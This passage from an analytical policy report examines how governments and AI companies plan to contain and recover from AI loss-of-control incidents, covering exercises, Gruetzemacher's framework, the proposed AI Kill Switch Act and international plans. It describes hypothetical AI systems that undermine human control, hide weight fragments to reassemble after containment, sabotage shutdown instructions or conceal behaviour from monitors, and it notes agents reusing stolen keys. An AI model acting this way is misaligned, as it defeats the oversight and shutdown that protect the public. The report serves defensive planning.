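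Vermeer suggests using specialised AI first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. This order is sensible because a hunter/killer AI would need a working network to reach infected computers. However, leaving the network on while the hunter works also gives the rogue AI more time to spread.

### Companies rehearsing the day after

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported that leading executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson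 said the company runs preparedness exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

This planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats will move fast to shut down AI but will struggle because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download open-weight models. They also assume that Congress will still be able to legislate and the companies will still have a business to defend. A Democratic aide told Axios that the parties worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID. People recovered from both with their governments intact. The companies may also be rehearsing technical recovery, but Curi's article describes little of it.

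Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, regards such exercises partly as lobbying. Politicians and journalists may treat an invented disaster as evidence of a threat only because important people have discussed it, and frightened politicians may then adopt the policies the exercise's sponsors prefer. Lawson traces this pattern through 30 years of American cyber policy. A 1996 RAND study, for example, described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson observes that cyberattacks had so far been Iran's least effective response in the 2026 war.

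Crisis exercises are not meant to forecast, so one poor forecast does not discredit the method, and Lawson agrees that people should make contingency plans. The criticism applies most strongly to private exercises whose results reach the public through anonymous executives. RAND publishes its scenarios, the make-up of its groups and the names of its funders, who include philanthropists worried about AI risk. Readers can therefore judge what the designers assumed.

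### Rehearsing a recovery that fails

Governments and researchers held or announced several other exercises in 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) summarises ten runs of an exercise, with 119 participants in total, about a pandemic that follows the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives discussed how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan.

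The G7 countries plan joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, according to remarks by Japan's finance minister reported in Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The official communiqué, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only discussions about cyber risk and better collective preparation. Officials had not announced a date for the exercises when EconoTimes published *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) on 17 October.

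Britain's Government Office for Science has published five possible AI futures for officials to test their policies against (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). These scenarios might help officials notice a slow build-up of dependence that a two-hour crisis exercise would miss, but they do not give officials practice in responding. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is a similar set of futures from Canada, based on a full-day exercise in spring 2025.

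The published summaries of these exercises mention no rehearsal of a failed recovery. Governments and companies keep many exercises secret, so such a rehearsal may have taken place.

Such a rehearsal would be fairly easy to design. It could start six weeks after the attack, with power back in half the country. The players learn that the first backup they restored contained the rogue agents, and they have to decide whether to disconnect the hospitals again when their emergency powers are about to expire. In another version, the players still hold office but the machines no longer respond to their orders. To test an entrenched system, the facilitator could reveal a dangerous fault in the AI that runs a country's payments, when switching it off would stop wages and food deliveries. The players might find no acceptable option, in which case the organisers would have a list of what to preserve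 before a real crisis.

All of these would still be discussions. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, points out that a completed assessment cannot establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. Live drills come closer to establishing this. If a hospital runs for a day without its AI system, its managers learn how many patients the staff can treat and which records they cannot open, so they can measure how much a shutdown disrupts care. However, a one-day drill will not reveal problems that take weeks to develop, and no government is likely to switch off a whole country's payments for practice.

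## AI emergency plans and the cases they treat as unrecoverable

Many players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished somebody had written a detailed plan before the crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had already urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have since drafted more specific plans. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University published in May 2026, deals most directly with unrecoverable cases.

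### How Gruetzemacher's framework works

Gruetzemacher starts from the 2026 international definition, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In the costly cases, responders need a plan for containment, neutralisation and recovery. Impossible cases "implicitly require no plan for Response and Recovery", and the only useful measure is to strengthen society's defences beforehand, so that regaining control would be very costly instead of impossible.

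The damaging cases are either adversarial, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, or accidental, where people lose control without any system intending it. For example, accidental loss of control can happen when many AI agents react to each other faster than people can intervene.

For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically when some measure crosses a limit and which people can quickly reset. American stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors use them to shut down. If someone tampers with the breaker, it should disconnect the system by default. Adversarial cases call for escalation, an idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. Officials take increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level, and keep each one in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

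Containment denies an AI what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power, listed roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do to people. The measures fall into three classes.

| Class | Effect on critical infrastructure | Adversarial AI | Accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none, at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, steps that need human approval |
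| 1 | Substantial restrictions | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher thinks AI developers are probably the only people who can stop a truly adversarial incident at Class 0, because they would see the warning signs first.

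The framework handles entrenched systems badly. It classifies "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over many years, as accidental, and therefore prescribes circuit breakers. The reasoning is that accidental failures stop once people break the links between systems. That is true of a stock-market crash caused by trading programs. But slow capture produces no sudden change to trip a breaker, and a hospital whose staff have forgotten its manual procedures still cannot treat patients after the AI is turned off.

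Neutralisation follows containment, and responders must complete it before they lift the containment, or they will have to start again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, together with a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the AI, which has learned from its first attempt. This scenario is speculative, and such a scattered model would run very slowly. OpenAI's agents did something much simpler in July 2026, when they used stolen key material that earlier agents had left in a server's storage.

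Gruetzemacher therefore wants computers to restart in a safe mode while technicians check them. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because it cannot quickly cut off the networks and power that a rogue AI needs. The surest methods are to leave some containment in place indefinitely or to replace the infrastructure, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage was close to existential.

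All this is much stricter than the British test, which requires only that there be no significant risk of imminent resurgence. Recovery can still begin before neutralisation is complete, as long as it doesn't undo the containment. For example, a government might restore electricity but keep the networks off.

The standard for recovery is also unusually demanding. Gruetzemacher draws on Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, to argue that people should judge a recovery partly by whether they can still change course afterwards. A recovery that repaired the infrastructure but concentrated power would be inadequate. For example, a government that restored electricity within a week but kept emergency control of every data centre would fail. This standard covers an entrenched actor, which the definition of loss of control leaves out. The paper doesn't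 explain how to measure success, though an auditor could start by checking whether a legislature can still revoke the emergency measures and voters can still remove the people who imposed them.

### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher's first kind of resilience is meant to keep containment possible by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. Robots, for instance, could be built to stop working unless a human-controlled facility regularly renewed a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker can override, and require two people to be present for a restart.

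The second kind makes containment less harmful by providing reserves of food and medicine and backup power. Under the shutdown rule, early action is then worthwhile on weaker evidence. Leaders would also be more willing to order a shutdown that people could survive. Gruetzemacher hopes this would deter an AI from trying to take control, though an agent that treats a shutdown only as an obstacle to its task may never weigh its chances of success.

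Both kinds of preparation are practical, and food reserves would help in many other disasters. But whoever controls the facility that renews the robots' permissions can disable every robot in the country, including those that belong to political opponents or to soldiers who refuse an illegal order. A safeguard against losing control to AI could help one person or party entrench their power, unless several independent bodies share the keys.

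### When responders cannot tell which case they face

No response can work if regaining control is impossible, but responders will not know at the time whether it is. By the second turn of the Robot Insurgency exercise, many players suspected they had already lost, and they had no way to check. In some incidents, regaining control will also go from difficult to impossible while officials discuss what to do.

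Planners can usefully ask how likely it must be that recovery is still possible for a response to be worth trying. Suppose a response does 100 units of harm and, if recovery is possible at all, has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. If the chance that recovery is possible is q, the response prevents an expected loss of 500q, so it is worth trying if q is above 20%. If preparation has cut the harm of the response to 10, the threshold falls to 2%. A response that does little harm can therefore be justified even when a case looks almost hopeless, and the plan for it has to exist before anyone knows whether the case is hopeless.

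Planners also need to plan for the response failing. Impossible cases need not end in extinction, and any survivors would live with whatever the response destroyed. A government that wrecked its own power grid in a hopeless fight would leave them worse off, so a plan should state when to stop escalating and what to leave intact. The framework has no such stopping rule. It also covers measures that might delay an impossible case, which shows the line between the two categories is less firm than the taxonomy makes it appear.

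Responders may also be unsure whether an incident is adversarial or accidental, and the two call for opposite responses. Circuit breakers are meant to allow quick resets, but a quick reset would help an adversarial AI. In July, OpenAI's staff restarted their agents within three days because they thought the problem was a compromised server. Gruetzemacher lists the difficulty of telling the two apart among the paper's limitations, along with the lack of any discussion of detection or international cooperation.

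### Waiting for the damage

The weakest part of the framework is its rule for moving up a class. To keep the response proportionate, Gruetzemacher proposes that Class 1 or Class 2 measures become justified when the damage from an incident reaches roughly what the measures themselves would cause.

Suppose a national network shutdown would cost $500 billion and a rogue AI has caused $5 billion of damage so far. Under the threshold, officials would wait. But that $5 billion is lost whatever they decide, so the decision should depend on how much further damage a shutdown would prevent. If the damage doubles every day, it will reach $500 billion in just under a week, and if the number of copies grows at the same rate, responders will have a hundred times as many to find. If officials lowered the threshold to $50 billion, they would act only a little over three days sooner.

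The rule can also lead to a pointless shutdown. If an AI does $500 billion of damage and technicians then delete every copy of it, the threshold has been met, but shutting down the network would do another $500 billion of damage without preventing any further harm.

Damage so far is an especially poor guide when the main loss is still to come. An AI that quietly copies itself for a month may do no measurable harm in that time, and the same is true of an official preparing a coup. The Californian weed records suggest that containment could be most likely to succeed during this quiet period.

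Elsewhere in the paper, Gruetzemacher uses a better test, which justifies Class 2 measures if the *threat* exceeds the cost of the shutdown. These measures would be reserved for imminent human disempowerment and would require very confident verification, which Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote may not be available quickly.

One advantage of damage thresholds is that people can count damage. A leader who wants to justify emergency powers can invent a future catastrophe much more easily than a hundred deaths. A damage threshold is therefore a reasonable backstop that obliges officials to act, provided they are also allowed to act earlier on other evidence.

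Several other plans offer such evidence. The frontier safety policies that AI companies publish, and that Zhang and colleagues want China to require, tie precautions to what a model can do. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company has to strengthen its security before anyone is hurt. But companies can rewrite their own policies. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The policy director of the evaluation group METR warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

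*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) uses a still more sensitive trigger. Before deploying a model, a company would have to write down why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If a company had claimed that its sandbox was secure, even a harmless escape by a single agent would count. The government would probably receive many trivial reports, but it could investigate them without shutting anything down.

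On the warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence that an AI is strategically concealing its behaviour. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and there are "limited containment options". A government that waited for level 5 would have the fewest ways to take drastic action when the case for it was strongest.

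RAND made much the same point a year before Gruetzemacher's paper. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control over significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Their recommendations focus on detection, escalation and containment, and they want developers to agree on escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

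### Who could order a shutdown

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reported that the British government lacked the legal power to restrict an AI system in an emergency. Gevao writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the think tank wants a future AI bill to let ministers obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis. TIME suggested that other countries might copy the idea. Ministers could probably make a company cut off British users, but they would find it harder to switch off a model running on servers abroad.

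The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but that the United States has no federal plan for responding to them. The federal government does have some power to intervene. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that the Commerce Department used export controls earlier that summer to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

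On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more direct power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after determining that a serious incident "has occurred".

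Incidents would include ten deaths, $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. An order could therefore come before any damage, but not before an incident, however strong the suspicion. Under a separate provision, the department would consider requiring companies to have graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, ready for use when there is a credible risk.

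The bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might have exempted OpenAI's July incident because it began in a cybersecurity test. A court could well decide that a test stops being structured once agents break into another company, but a law for emergencies should not leave this open. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, so a report on OpenAI's server failure of 4 July would have been due on 19 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. California's law allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

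The kill-switch bill covers restoration more thoroughly than most of these plans. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights, which would let investigators study the fault and make it possible to reverse a mistaken shutdown.

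The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the order would last until someone lifted it, whereas British emergency regulations expire.

The power also applies only to companies. A fine of up to $20 million a day gives a company good reason to obey an order, but it doesn't stop copies that are already running elsewhere. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu justified the urgency by citing break-ins by closed-weight models, the kind a kill switch can stop most easily. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

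### Containment with no end date

Stix and colleagues think economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more and more access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems have, or can get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or a simple malfunction, and nobody can rule out malfunctions even if researchers solve alignment. Stix and colleagues do not expect one well-managed crisis to return society to safety. They propose holding the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

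This amounts to permanent containment without neutralisation. That is realistic, because the source of the danger would remain as long as people used powerful AI. But suspension has to work every year, so the yearly risk of failure would have to keep falling. Stix and colleagues suggest lowering it by giving each system only the access its task requires. An AI that can read a power station's sensors but cannot operate its switches is less dangerous when it fails, and easier to remove.

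RAND's "Rideout" strategy applies a similar approach to rivalry between states. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, and keep its leaders' long-term options open, rather than try to win a race to AGI or slow it down. If a country could survive being second, it would have less reason to race. However, the strategy is designed for foreign rivals, so it is less useful if US leaders themselves threaten to close off everyone else's options.

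Long-lasting containment conflicts with one of the main safeguards in emergency law, which is that a democracy's emergency powers normally end unless somebody renews them. Gruetzemacher would keep severe measures in place until somebody verifies that the AI is gone. Both defaults guard against an irreversible outcome, because a dormant AI could return if a network shutdown expired, and a government could keep control of the network for good if it didn't.

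Legislators could reduce this conflict by setting an expiry date for the executive's authority over the measure instead of for the measure itself. For example, the network would stay off after 30 days, but parliament or a court would then decide when to restore it. That body would need independent technical advice and a way to meet while the internet was down.

### Plans that count on a lesson

China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, follow the four phases of the country's emergency law. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and ask companies to prepare, monitor their models automatically, respond quickly and review what they did. Earlier that year, China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

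Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies for the first two phases, prevention and early warning. For the last phase, recovery and reconstruction, they suggest investigations that do not assign blame, revised safety policies, and exercises based on past incidents and near misses. These are good practices, but they include little reconstruction. That is fine when a chatbot fails and its owner can restore the service. After a catastrophe comparable to a major earthquake, the kind the paper addresses, somebody would also have to restore hospitals, payments and public authority before an investigation could begin.

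Chinese regulators have also acted against a possible source of dependence before any catastrophe. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They were worried about data security, not entrenchment, but an agency that has not built its work around an agent can easily stop using it.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) hope that governments will learn from an AI crisis what they have not learned from warnings. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make a binding agreement close to impossible now, but that a serious shock could briefly make cooperation attractive.

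Wilkinson and colleagues' best example of a crisis that led to reform is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts but led to few lasting arrangements for handling other global threats, as governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. Because a crisis does not guarantee reform, they want governments to prepare by drafting treaties in advance, setting up hotlines and defining what would trigger emergency powers. Drafting early has worked before. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment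 in 2016.

Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but their argument depends on governments still being able to negotiate after the first one, as they were in all the historical cases it draws on. An AI shock that entrenched a ruler or ended human control would leave no such opportunity. A survivable crisis could also be dangerous because it weakens vetoes. That may help a treaty pass, but vetoes can also stop a leader from keeping emergency powers. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise this danger and call for judicial limits and transparency.

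Their examples also suggest that cooperation may be hard after an attack by a rogue AI. The officials in RAND's exercise could not tell at first whether China, terrorists or an AI was responsible. Their situation was closer to the quarrels over COVID-19 than to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on what had gone wrong. The proposed preparations are still worthwhile, because governments that have a treaty ready for a catastrophe could also sign it after a small incident.

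### What the plans keep from ordinary doctrine

| Practice | What AI plans do with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Extend it from infected networks to computing, robots and power | Kept and enlarged |
| Graded escalation | Match measures to severity, though some plans also count capabilities and behaviour | Kept, sometimes with earlier triggers |
| Rehearsal | Ask AI companies as well as governments to practise | Kept, mostly for the response |
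| Offline backups | Mention backup systems and earlier models, but rarely how to protect them | Largely dropped |
| Expiry dates on emergency powers | Set none in the kill-switch bill, and keep severe measures until verification in Gruetzemacher's framework | Dropped or reversed |
| After-action learning | Extend it to near misses and weakened safety claims | Kept and moved earlier |

Graded escalation is riskier against an adversarial AI than in a flood, because the AI can watch each step and prepare for the next. If officials need two days to authorise each of four steps and the AI's copies double daily, there will be 256 times as many copies when the last step begins. For cases that spread quickly, planners could use fewer steps or let local operators isolate their own systems without waiting. When the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, some British hospital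 trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not arrived early enough. By that evening, a security researcher had stopped the spread by registering a domain name. The trusts could not have known this would happen, and their precaution was reasonable.

The neglect of offline backups is harder to defend. The kill-switch bill could require a company to keep an earlier version of its model available, but it does not require the company to store that version where a rogue AI cannot reach it, or to check it for the same fault. Maersk's recovery depended on a copy the malware could not reach. Gruetzemacher's reserves of food and power are a valuable backup for people, but they would run down while engineers looked for software they could trust.

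Most of the plans assume that a responder will survive and still have authority. Britain's proposed powers belong to ministers, the American ones to a cabinet secretary, and the Chinese guidelines rely on companies and the state. Gruetzemacher, however, considers shutdowns that take effect by default if nobody can reach the people in charge, and circuit breakers with extreme thresholds in case an AI has damaged people's ability to respond. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could cut off a country's power when nobody was available to overrule it.

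The plans' assumptions about stopping the source depend on where the AI is running. The kill switch works on a company's own servers. Gruetzemacher's measures also work beyond them, but would do much more harm to the public. Neither can remove an entrenched system that people need unless a substitute already exists. The plans' largest omission is the case of an entrenched actor. Most of the new powers would go to governments and AI companies, which could themselves become entrenched. If they did, only the proposals for outside scrutiny and Gruetzemacher's standard for recovery would offer any protection.
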